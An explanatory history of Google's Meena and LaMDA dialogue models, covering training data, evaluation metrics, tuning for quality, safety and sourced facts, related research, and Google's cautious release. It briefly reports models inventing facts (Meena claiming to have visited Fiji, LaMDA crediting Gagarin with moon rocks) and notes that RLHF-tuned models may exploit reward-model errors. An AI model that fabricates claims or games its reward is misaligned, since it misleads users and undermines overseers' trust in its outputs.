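# LaMDA: Google's dialogue language model, from Meena to Bard

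## 2020–2021: From Meena to a larger model trained on conversations and web text

LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, was a family of conversational AI models that Google announced in May 2021 and described in a research paper in January 2022. It grew out of Meena, Google's 2020 chatbot, and in February 2023 it became the first model behind Bard, Google's response to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

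Meena and LaMDA were both language models, programs that learn to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. They write by predicting a token, appending it to the text and predicting again. A neural network computes the predictions using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

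Both models used the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that also underlies OpenAI's GPT models. Google explained, in a passage quoted by The Next Web (2021), that a Transformer takes in many words and uses the relationships between them to predict which words come next. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and it was Meena's only stage.

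### Meena's data and design

Most chatbots of the time were built for one job. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that such bots work well only while users stay close to the expected use, and they wanted one that could talk about nearly anything. Earlier general-purpose bots, such as Mitsuku and Microsoft's XiaoIce, relied on hand-built rules, stored replies and modules to manage the dialogue. Nobody knew whether a larger single network trained on more conversation could do without these parts. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) built Meena to find out, and described it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

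Meena's training text came from public social media conversations. These form trees, with an opening message at the root and replies branching off below. Any path down a tree is a conversation, and each message on the path gave one training example, with that message as the response and up to seven turns before it as the context.

The team removed messages that had fewer than 2 or more than 128 tokens, were less than 70% alphabetic, or contained a link. It also removed messages from users with "bot" in their usernames, texts that appeared more than 100 times, replies that mostly copied the message above them, and anything that a commercial classifier flagged as possibly unsafe or offensive. When it removed a message, it also removed every reply beneath it. This left 867 million pairs of context and response, containing 40 billion words. The text came to 341 gigabytes, more than eight times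 the amount used for GPT-2.

Meena had an encoder-decoder (sequence-to-sequence) design, in which an encoder reads the context and a decoder writes the response. It had one Evolved Transformer block in the encoder and 13 in the decoder. The Evolved Transformer is a variant of the Transformer that an automated evolutionary search produced.

Training had a single target, which was to lower perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a test text n tokens long, then

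perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always splits its probability evenly between ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. Meena scored 10.2 with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. The largest ordinary Transformer the team trained for the same number of steps scored 10.7.

The best Meena model trained for 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU-v3 chips, processing more than 4 million tokens a second, or about 10 trillion in total. The training data contained only 61 billion tokens, so the model went through it about 164 times. The team saw signs of overfitting, where predictions keep improving on the training text while getting worse on unseen text, so they added a small amount of dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

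### Scoring a conversation

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't directly measure the quality of a reply. To measure that, Adiwardana and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. In their example, someone says "I love tennis." The reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that agrees and mentions Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. A reply that makes no sense is automatically marked as not specific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the simple average of the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

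The second question is meant to penalize evasive replies. The team wrote a trivial program, GenericBot, that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

The labels were somewhat noisy, with crowdworkers agreeing with one another 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. As a check, the team asked separately whether replies looked human-like. Across chatbots, those judgments correlated closely with SSA (R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit).

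Google used two kinds of test. The static test used 1,477 fixed contexts of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers labelled each reply. In the interactive test, people chatted with a bot about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labelled its replies as they went. Each model normally had 100 such conversations. Unlike the judges in a Turing test, the participants knew from the start that they were talking to a chatbot. For a human baseline, Google volunteers held 100 conversations with each other.

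### How Meena picked its replies

A language model gives probabilities for the next token, and something still has to turn these into a reply. Meena used a method the team named sample-and-rank. The model writes N candidate replies independently, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and sends the candidate that it rates most probable overall. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draws are. If the network gives token i the raw score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it is

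pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model produced them. Lower values favour common, safe words, while higher values allow more rare words, such as names, but also more mistakes. The base version of Meena used N = 20 and T = 0.88.

The usual alternative to random sampling is beam search, which looks directly for a probable reply by keeping the few most probable partial replies at each step and extending only those. The team tried both methods on the same model with the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Beam search ranked "Why don't you like the ocean?" first, and seven of its ten best replies were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love it." The random samples were far more varied. One was about a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology, and another was about a childhood in the desert. The top-ranked sample was odder, praising the ocean because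 "it doesn't have anything in it."

The model assigned much higher probabilities to the beam-search replies, with length-adjusted log-probabilities from −1.70 to −3.31, compared with −12.98 to −17.90 for the samples. So the most probable reply can be a poor one, and ranking seems to help only when the candidates are varied and not too many. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 20 added about ten points of SSA, but increasing it to 400 made replies less sensible, perhaps because a wide enough search starts to find replies like those from beam search.

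### What the tests found

In free conversation, the base version of Meena scored 72% SSA. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.0 while allowing only the 40 most probable tokens at each step increased the score to 74%. In about a third of conversations, the base model began to repeat itself towards the end. In one, it repeatedly told a user who had accused it of lying that it would love to go to Japan. The team added a crude rule that discarded any candidate response sharing a long run of words with an earlier turn, and SSA rose to 79%.

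Humans scored 86%. Of their turns, 97% made sense but only 75% were specific, since people also give generic replies such as "ok" and "that's nice". Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two well-known older bots, each scored 56%, while DialoGPT scored 48% and XiaoIce scored 31%.

The gap between Meena and its rivals is large, but the comparison was not entirely even, as Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged. They had to write their own reply-selection code for DialoGPT. They tested the free website version of Mitsuku, not the one that won competitions. XiaoIce's makers designed it to keep users engaged over the long term, with empathy as a goal. The volunteers who tested it mostly shared one account, which interfered with its memory of the user.

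Meena's most important result for later work was that interactive SSA rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. The team trained many versions of the model, with different sizes, designs and training lengths, and a linear fit across them had an R² of 0.93. This was a surprise, because earlier work had found that automatic scores tracked human judgments of dialogue poorly. It also suggested that lowering perplexity alone might be enough to reach human-level SSA, and the obvious way to lower it was to train a bigger model on more data.

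That inference calls for caution because all the data points came from one family of models trained on one dataset, and the researchers did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. Perplexity was also not the only thing that affected the score. The rise from 72% to 79%, half the distance to the human result, came entirely from changes in how the program chose among replies.

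SSA was also a narrow measure. The fixed contexts were mostly small talk, without arithmetic or harder factual questions, and the free conversations were too short to test long-term memory and perhaps gave too much weight to greetings and goodbyes. The authors named humour, empathy and deep reasoning as qualities that a fuller measure might include. A reply could also score full marks for a made-up claim. In one of the paper's samples, Meena was asked about Fiji and said it had been there once and that it was the most beautiful place it had ever seen. That reply was labelled sensible and specific.

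### LaMDA's design and size

Google did not release Meena to the public, but it pursued the plan. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described models of 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, the largest about 50 times the size of Meena. They trained the two smaller models to measure the effect of size alone, and found that it improved the quality of replies considerably but their safety much less.

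Meena was a sequence-to-sequence model with a separate encoder to read the context, but LaMDA was a decoder-only Transformer, like GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. In LaMDA, the context and reply formed a single sequence of tokens, and the same network predicted each token from those before it. Some popular accounts mistakenly call LaMDA a sequence-to-sequence model too.

The figure of 137 billion can be checked from the published dimensions. The network had 64 layers and represented each token inside it as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer had two main parts:

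- **Attention**, which relates tokens to one another. It had 128 "heads" of width 128, or 16,384 in total, and needed four tables of parameters, each 8,192 by 16,384.
- **Feed-forward**, which processes each token separately. In the gated version that LaMDA used, it needed three tables, each 8,192 by 65,536.

The total is therefore

64 × (4 × 8,192 × 16,384 + 3 × 8,192 × 65,536) ≈ 137.4 billion.

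Three quarters of the model's parameters are in its feed-forward layers. The parameter count excludes the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers and would add less than 0.3 billion parameters for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

For choosing replies, the pre-trained LaMDA kept Meena's sample-and-rank, now with 16 candidates.

### Conversations plus web text

When Google announced LaMDA, it said the model differed from most others because it was trained on dialogue, The Next Web reported. Dialogue made up only half of the pre-training data, according to the LaMDA paper. The full dataset, called Infiniset, held 1.56 trillion words (2.81 trillion tokens), nearly 40 times as many words as Meena's. More than 90% of it was in English.

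| Source | Share of Infiniset |
|---|---|
| Dialogue from public forums | 50% |
| C4, a large public collection of web text | 12.5% |
| Pages about programming (Q&A sites, tutorials and the like) | 12.5% |
| English Wikipedia | 12.5% |
| Other English web pages | 6.25% |
| Non-English web pages | 6.25% |

Thoppilan and colleagues chose this mixture to make the model robust in conversation while keeping its ability to do other things, such as writing code. They did not test other mixtures, but it is fairly clear that training on encyclopedia articles, tutorials and foreign-language pages taught LaMDA to continue those kinds of text as well as chat, so it could serve as a general language model before any further training. The finished chatbot kept some of this ability. In one transcript, it wrote a working Python function to reverse a string, though its attempt at the same task in C++ left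 out the function itself.

*Google LaMDA LLM*, an online index of research papers involving the model, describes LaMDA as a standard test model for Google's work on scale and as most similar to GPT-3 in design and capabilities. According to the index, Google staff were for a time not allowed to name LaMDA in their papers, which referred only to unnamed Transformers of up to 137 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) did name LaMDA. It used 13 sizes of the model, alongside GPT-3 and others, to look for tasks that small models fail and large ones suddenly manage. These included unscrambling words and an unusual form of arithmetic, which have little to do with chat.

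### How much computing, and how much text

Pre-training the largest LaMDA took 1,024 TPU-v3 chips 57.7 days. Thoppilan and colleagues put each chip at 123 trillion operations a second and 56.5% utilization, so the total was

0.565 × 123 × 10¹² × 1,024 × 57.7 × 86,400 ≈ 3.55 × 10²³ operations.

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, about 12% fewer than LaMDA. Google therefore had a model comparable to GPT-3 in training compute by the beginning of 2022 at the latest. Google's researchers also estimated that LaMDA's training run used 451 megawatt-hours of electricity, about 40% as much as GPT-3's.

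Published figures disagree on how much text the model saw in that time. The LaMDA paper lists 3 million training steps of 256,000 tokens each, or about 770 billion tokens. Its compute total of 3.55 × 10²³ operations implies about 430 billion. Training a Transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this estimate divides the total by 6 × 137.4 billion. Two other papers with Google or DeepMind researchers among their authors give different figures. *Emergent Abilities* lists 674 billion tokens and 5.54 × 10²³ operations, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists 168 billion tokens.

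| Basis | Tokens seen | Share of Infiniset | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoppilan and colleagues, steps × batch size | 770 billion | 27% | 5.6 |
| *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | 674 billion | 24% | 4.9 |
| Thoppilan and colleagues, from total compute | 430 billion | 15% | 3.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 168 billion | 6% | 1.2 |

An ambiguity in the LaMDA paper may be part of the problem. One passage gives 123 trillion operations a second as the speed the chips achieved, but the calculation above treats it as their maximum speed and takes 56.5% of it. Without that factor, the total rises to about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, or 760 billion tokens, which fits the number of steps well. But if 123 trillion was the maximum, the chips would have had to run at full speed for 57.7 days without a pause to reach that total, which is not believable. The comparison with GPT-3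 also depends on which reading is right. At 168 billion tokens, LaMDA would have needed less than half as much computing as GPT-3.

By all of these figures, LaMDA's training covered much less than one full pass of its data, whereas Meena's had made 164 passes. This turned out to be an inefficient use of computing. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Their own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed both GPT-3 and a DeepMind model four times its size. Their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later studies have reproduced the rule.

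By this rule, the best predictions from LaMDA's training budget of 3.55 × 10²³ operations would come from a model of about 54 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Infiniset had more than enough text for that, and the smaller model, well under half LaMDA's size, would also have needed less computation for every conversation.

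## January 2022: How LaMDA was tuned for quality, safety and sourced facts

Making LaMDA bigger did little to make it safer. Thoppilan and colleagues found that after pre-training alone, 84.8% of replies from the 2-billion-parameter version were safe, compared with 88.0% from the 137-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen or human-labelled examples, raised the smaller version's share of safe replies to 93.8%.

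Quality also improved slowly with size. The share of replies that made sense rose from 76.6% to 80.2% as the model grew almost 70-fold. At that rate, an untuned model would have to be roughly a million times larger still to reach the 92.3% that the largest LaMDA scored after tuning. An extrapolation that far from so few points is unreliable, but scale alone clearly would not have closed the gap soon. The tuned 2-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 137-billion-parameter model on five of the six main measures.

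Tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, about one six-hundredth of the chip time used for pre-training. The expensive part was paying people to talk to the model, judge its replies and correct them.

### What people rated

The team kept sensibleness and specificity, the two halves of Meena's SSA score, and added a third measure of quality, interestingness. A reply can be sensible and specific without being helpful, such as telling someone who asks how to throw a ball to pick it up and then throw it. Crowdworkers marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Five people judged each reply, and it needed three votes to pass. Only replies that passed on specificity could count as interesting.

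Groundedness measures what share of the replies that make claims about the outside world are supported by an authoritative source. Informativeness divides the same number of supported replies by all replies, so a reply like "That's a great idea", which makes no such claim, lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness. A grounded reply can still be false, since the source may be wrong, but the user can check the source.

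Safety is the share of replies that break none of a list of rules, which fall into three groups:

- Replies must not create a risk of harm. This covers violence, self-harm, sexual content and dangerous goods, and also medical claims and financial advice.
- They must not treat people unjustly, for instance through slurs, dehumanizing comparisons or claims that one group is inferior to another.
- They must not spread harmful misinformation or opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, including support for or opposition to a political party.

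Crowdworkers and volunteers then produced the training data by talking to LaMDA.

| Aim | Conversations | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6,400 | Ratings for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness |
| Safety | 8,000 | Ratings against each group of safety rules |
| Groundedness | 4,000 | Search queries and corrected replies |

The LaMDA paper gives the size of the quality data as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The second figure is about half the first, so it probably counts only LaMDA's turns.

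For the safety data, some participants chatted naturally, some raised topics they considered sensitive, and others tried to provoke a rule-breaking reply. Three people judged each of the 48,348 replies, and about one in seven was unsafe. Harmful content was the most common problem, with 5,570 cases, ahead of bias with 2,560 and misinformation with 1,260. Some replies had more than one problem.

### From candidates to a reply

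The tuned LaMDA still generated several candidate replies and sent the highest-ranked one, but it now ranked them by how it predicted people would rate them rather than by how probable they were under the model.

The component that predicts such ratings is called a discriminator, and in LaMDA it was the same network that wrote the replies. The team turned each human rating into a line of text containing the conversation, the reply, a quality and its score, ending in, for example, "SENSIBLE 1" or "UNSAFE 0". Training on these lines taught the network to predict the score. To rate a new reply, the system appended the word "SENSIBLE" and read off the probability the network assigned to "1". This took very little extra computation, because the network had already processed the conversation and the reply while writing.

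LaMDA first dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

The team gave sensibleness triple weight simply because that worked well in its trials. Suppose a user writes that an aunt has left them $10,000 and asks what to do with it. The numbers below are invented, and the safety threshold is 0.80.

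| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put it all into gold. It always goes up in the end." | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 4.15 |
| "How kind of her! Is there something you've always wanted to do?" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 3.95 |
| "That's nice." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The gold tip has the highest score, but the safety filter removes it before the ranking because it is investment advice. LaMDA sends the second reply. The third is the safest and makes just as much sense, but it ranks lower because it would fit almost any good news.

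The team also used the discriminators to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, keeping the 800,000 that looked safe, sensible, specific and interesting. They then trained LaMDA to write replies like those. This should have improved the candidate replies before they were ranked, although the published scores don't separate this effect from that of the ranking.

### Looking things up

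Facts needed a different approach because a model can memorize a tennis player's age, but the answer changes every year. The team therefore connected LaMDA to a toolset of a search system, a calculator and a translator. The toolset ran a line of text through all three tools and returned any results. The calculator returned 7856 for "135+7721" but nothing for a question about someone's age, so that answer had to come from the search system.

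To teach LaMDA to use the toolset, crowdworkers read its replies and looked for claims that needed checking. They skipped common knowledge and anything LaMDA had made up about its own persona. They looked up the remaining claims with the same tools, rewrote the replies to match what they found and added links to web sources. LaMDA then learned to imitate the searches and the rewriting.

One of the paper's authors asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The exchange went through these steps:

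1. LaMDA drafted an enthusiastic reply, which the user would not normally see. It included the claim that Gascoigne had helped inspire the painter Joan Miró. That is hardly possible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s.
2. LaMDA sent the toolset the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The search system returned a snippet from a gallery's website about artists who find their calling late in life.
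3. LaMDA repeated the query and got the second-ranked result, which mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture.
4. LaMDA wrote a new reply that left out Miró, mentioned the flower arranging and linked to the gallery's page.

At each step, the first word of LaMDA's output determined whether the text went to the toolset or to the user. No hand-written rule set what it searched for or when it stopped, apart from a limit of four queries in this case.

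### What tuning changed

These are the percentages for the 137-billion-parameter model at each stage.

| Measure | Before tuning | After quality and safety tuning | After all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

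The quality scores come from Meena's static test. The safety test used 1,458 turns from the adversarial conversations, held back from training. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that they had made the safety and groundedness tests especially difficult. The 4.8% unsafe rate after tuning therefore does not estimate how often LaMDA gave unsafe replies in ordinary chat.

Tuning improved every measure, but LaMDA gave interesting replies more often because fewer of its replies were generic, not because its specific replies were wittier or more insightful. Only specific replies could count as interesting, and about a third of those did, both before tuning (15.8 out of 49.8) and after it (25.7 out of 79.0).

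Groundedness rose ten points before LaMDA had any tools. One likely reason is that crowdworkers rating quality were instructed to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, so the quality ranking already penalized some false claims. The toolset added another five points, mainly by adding supported facts rather than removing unsupported ones. Dividing informativeness by groundedness shows that 71% of replies made claims about the outside world before tuning, 74% after the first stage and 85% at the end. Replies with unsupported claims therefore fell from about 30% of all replies to 24% after the first stage, and then only to 23%.

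LaMDA scored higher on interestingness than crowdworkers who wrote replies to the same contexts, and it came close to them on several other measures. The team acknowledged that this comparison was weak because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. LaMDA was also more informative than crowdworkers who could not search, but far less informative than those who could.

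### Mount Everest and moon rocks

The team also tested whether LaMDA could play a role. They opened a conversation with a single greeting in which the model introduced itself as Mount Everest, and crowdworkers then asked it questions. The tuned model's replies were rated helpful, meaning both correct and useful, 65% of the time, against 18% for the untuned model. The two stayed in character at similar rates, 91% for the tuned model and 85% for the untuned one. When someone asked the untuned model how tall it was, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of such information. When the models played a music recommender, 57% of the tuned model's replies were rated helpful, against 31% of the untuned model's.

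Even with its tools, LaMDA playing Mount Everest gave facts that crowdworkers could not trace to a known source in about 30% of replies. Other conversations show how the lookup could fail, since a calculator only helps if the model turns the question into the right calculation. LaMDA correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. But when a user asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 out of 184,624, LaMDA said 164,292, and the correct answer is 166,253. When the user rephrased the question slightly, it answered six and linked to a homework website.

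In another conversation, a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA twice corrected the user, explaining that Gagarin had gone into space but not to the moon, but a few turns later it said he had brought back moon rocks.

The safety tuning also had uneven results. Asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the untuned model answered "Uranium" and the tuned one told the user to see a doctor. But when a user said they felt depressed, the tuned model recommended stand-up comedy, while the untuned one suggested a walk, a call to a friend and, if those failed, a psychiatrist.

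Thoppilan and colleagues listed several weaknesses in the safety work. Everyone who provoked or rated replies for the safety data was in the United States, and the rules reflected American society. The people trying to provoke LaMDA mostly found common problems and could easily have missed rare, serious ones. Because a single score covered all the rules, mild profanity counted the same as instructions for violence, and a developer could not tighten one rule without tightening the others.

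### Ratings as a filter and ratings as a reward

Two months after the LaMDA paper, OpenAI published another way to use human judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test, and trained the model in three steps:

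1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate reward model learned to predict these preferences.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted its parameters so that its answers earned higher rewards. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model produced in the first step.

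The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Training fits these numbers so that

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

LaMDA used ratings mainly to choose among replies it had already written and to filter the conversations it learned from. Training never rewarded or penalized the part that wrote replies for its own attempts. LaMDA's answer could therefore be no better than its best candidate, and it had to write all the candidates every time. RLHF changes the model's output probabilities so that a single attempt is more likely to be good. However, the model may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, so the third step includes a penalty.

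Both projects found that human feedback could make up for a large difference in model size. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the models had different purposes. LaMDA's labels came from open-ended conversation, while chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. None of InstructGPT's three steps included anything like LaMDA's toolset.

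Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success. Published scores for InstructGPT and LaMDA can't establish whether RLHF is why ChatGPT succeeded and LaMDA did not, because the two had different base models, tasks and raters. Testing this would require training the same model with RLHF and with LaMDA's tuning method, then having the same people judge the results.

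Much of both recipes is now standard. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes reward models, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning that includes tool use, and the fine-tuning data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) covers multi-turn dialogue, safety and tools.

### Research with the untuned model

Google's researchers also used LaMDA without its dialogue tuning, as a general language model. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) taught the pre-trained 137-billion-parameter version to follow written instructions, and described the resulting model, FLAN, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They collected 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and judging a review's sentiment, and wrote ten differently worded templates for each. To check that FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, they tested it only on types of task they had left out of its training.

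Given no worked examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But its tuning method did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which the model had already learned in pre-training, and it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. It also suited academic tests better than everyday requests. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN datasets, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting model's 78% of the time. Ouyang's team noted that classification and question answering, the main tasks in such datasets, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

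Researchers also used LaMDA to test chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few problems solved step by step and the model continues in the same way. The method requires no further training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used eight such examples to test models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The models included LaMDA and PaLM, a newer Google model with up to 540 billion parameters.

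| Model | Correct, answer only (%) | Correct, with written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The reasoning steps themselves seem to have mattered. The largest LaMDA scored 6.4% when the researchers had it write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning only after the answer. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no logical sense, which is probably why the method hurt their performance.

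Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions from the largest LaMDA model. Just under half were almost right, with a small arithmetic error or one missing step, while the rest showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Using a calculator to redo the arithmetic in LaMDA's written steps raised its score from 14.3% to 17.8%.

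## 2020–2022: Why Google held LaMDA back, and what AI Test Kitchen let people try

Google described Meena and LaMDA in research papers, but hardly anyone outside the company could talk to either model until August 2022. The models' developers had wanted a release since 2020. The fullest account is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal story by Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner, also available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Much of the story relies on unnamed sources.

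### The refused releases

Meena's team hoped to release the chatbot at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 and co-wrote the Meena paper. A Google spokesman told the Journal only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

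Google gave a similar public explanation in January 2020, when Adiwardana and Luong introduced Meena. They wrote that safety and bias were difficult problems and that Google was not releasing a demo for now.

Google had adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify possible drone targets. The principles include avoiding unjust effects on people, particularly those related to characteristics such as race or religion, and testing AI "in constrained environments" where appropriate (Google, 2023). The principles included no score that a chatbot had to reach, so executives had to use their judgment. Meena's published results were little help because SSA measured only whether replies were sensible and specific, and an insult can be both. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users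 got it to produce statements supporting Hitler.

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started the project as a sideline. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, joined later. From 2020 the two looked for ways to put the model into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions. De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to give outside researchers access, and later to offer a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, citing safety and fairness at least once. Kruppa and Schechner attribute this part of the story to unnamed people familiar with the efforts.

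Meanwhile, the risks of large language models had become a subject of public dispute. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper about those risks and complained to colleagues. Google said that it had not fired her and that the research was not rigorous enough.

### Pluto and a paper airplane

Google first showed LaMDA to the public on 18 May 2021 at its I/O developer conference, where chief executive Sundar Pichai presented two recorded conversations. SiliconANGLE's *Google shows off advances in conversational AI, search and TPU chips* (2021) describes one in which LaMDA played Pluto and answered questions about what a visitor would see there. In the other, LaMDA played a paper airplane, and a person asked about its worst travel experiences. People briefed on the event told Kruppa and Schechner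 that researchers had prepared the examples only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

Pichai said that Google wanted LaMDA to meet its "incredibly high standards on fairness, accuracy, safety and privacy" (Google, 2021), and that the company looked forward to adding conversation features to Assistant, Search and Workspace, its office software. He gave no dates and did not say how Google would decide whether the model met those standards. Google's blog post announcing LaMDA listed dangers such as bias, hateful language and misleading information, and said that people could misuse a model even if its training text had been carefully vetted.

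The announcement did not satisfy De Freitas and Shazeer. According to unnamed people, Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. The company's product, Character.AI, came out in 2022 and let people create and talk to chatbots that played characters such as Socrates. "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer said in an interview posted online in January 2023.

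Google brought both men back in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to Character's technology. Shazeer became a technical lead of Gemini, the family of models that had by then replaced LaMDA. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company's earliest days.

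### What people could do in AI Test Kitchen

At I/O in May 2022, a year after the Pluto demo, Google announced LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying it. According to The Decoder, Pichai said thousands of Google employees had already tested the model. The app had three demos.

| Demo | What the user typed | What LaMDA did | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine It | One place or scene | Described it, then answered follow-up questions that the user picked from a list | Inventiveness |
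| List It | One goal or topic | Broke it into steps, which the user could break down further | Dividing up a complex task |
| Talk About It (Dogs Edition) | Free messages | Chatted about dogs | Staying on topic |

In the conference demo of Imagine It, Google entered "I'm at the deepest part of the ocean" and LaMDA described a submarine in the Mariana Trench, according to Engadget's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model*.

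Two of AI Test Kitchen's three demos let users write only a single line, and the third was meant to talk only about dogs. In an open chat box, people can change the subject, ask for an essay or some code, and spend twenty turns looking for a weakness. The demos' limits ruled out most of what people later did with ChatGPT and made some known failures much less likely. For example, LaMDA's claim about Gagarin's moon rocks came several turns into a conversation about history.

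Google gave the app to its employees first and planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. In late August 2022 it opened a waiting list to the US public. It admitted people in small groups, starting with Android users, and an iPhone version was due some weeks later, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen* (2022). Britain, Australia and New Zealand followed. Meta was less restrictive and that August put its chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a website where adults in the United States could chat with it freely.

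In a separate project, Google also let some professional writers use its models, with mixed results. Fortune (2023) reported that the AI produced dull, clichéd sentences and showed some gender bias when writing or rewriting text.

Before opening AI Test Kitchen in Australia, Google asked product experts to attack LaMDA and look for harmful replies. Chung (2022) wrote in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* that they found the model sometimes stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. It also had trouble telling innocent prompts from hostile ones, and sometimes failed to reply when a prompt contained certain terms. Google filtered words and phrases that broke its rules and added methods to keep conversations on topic. Chung wrote that these protections had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

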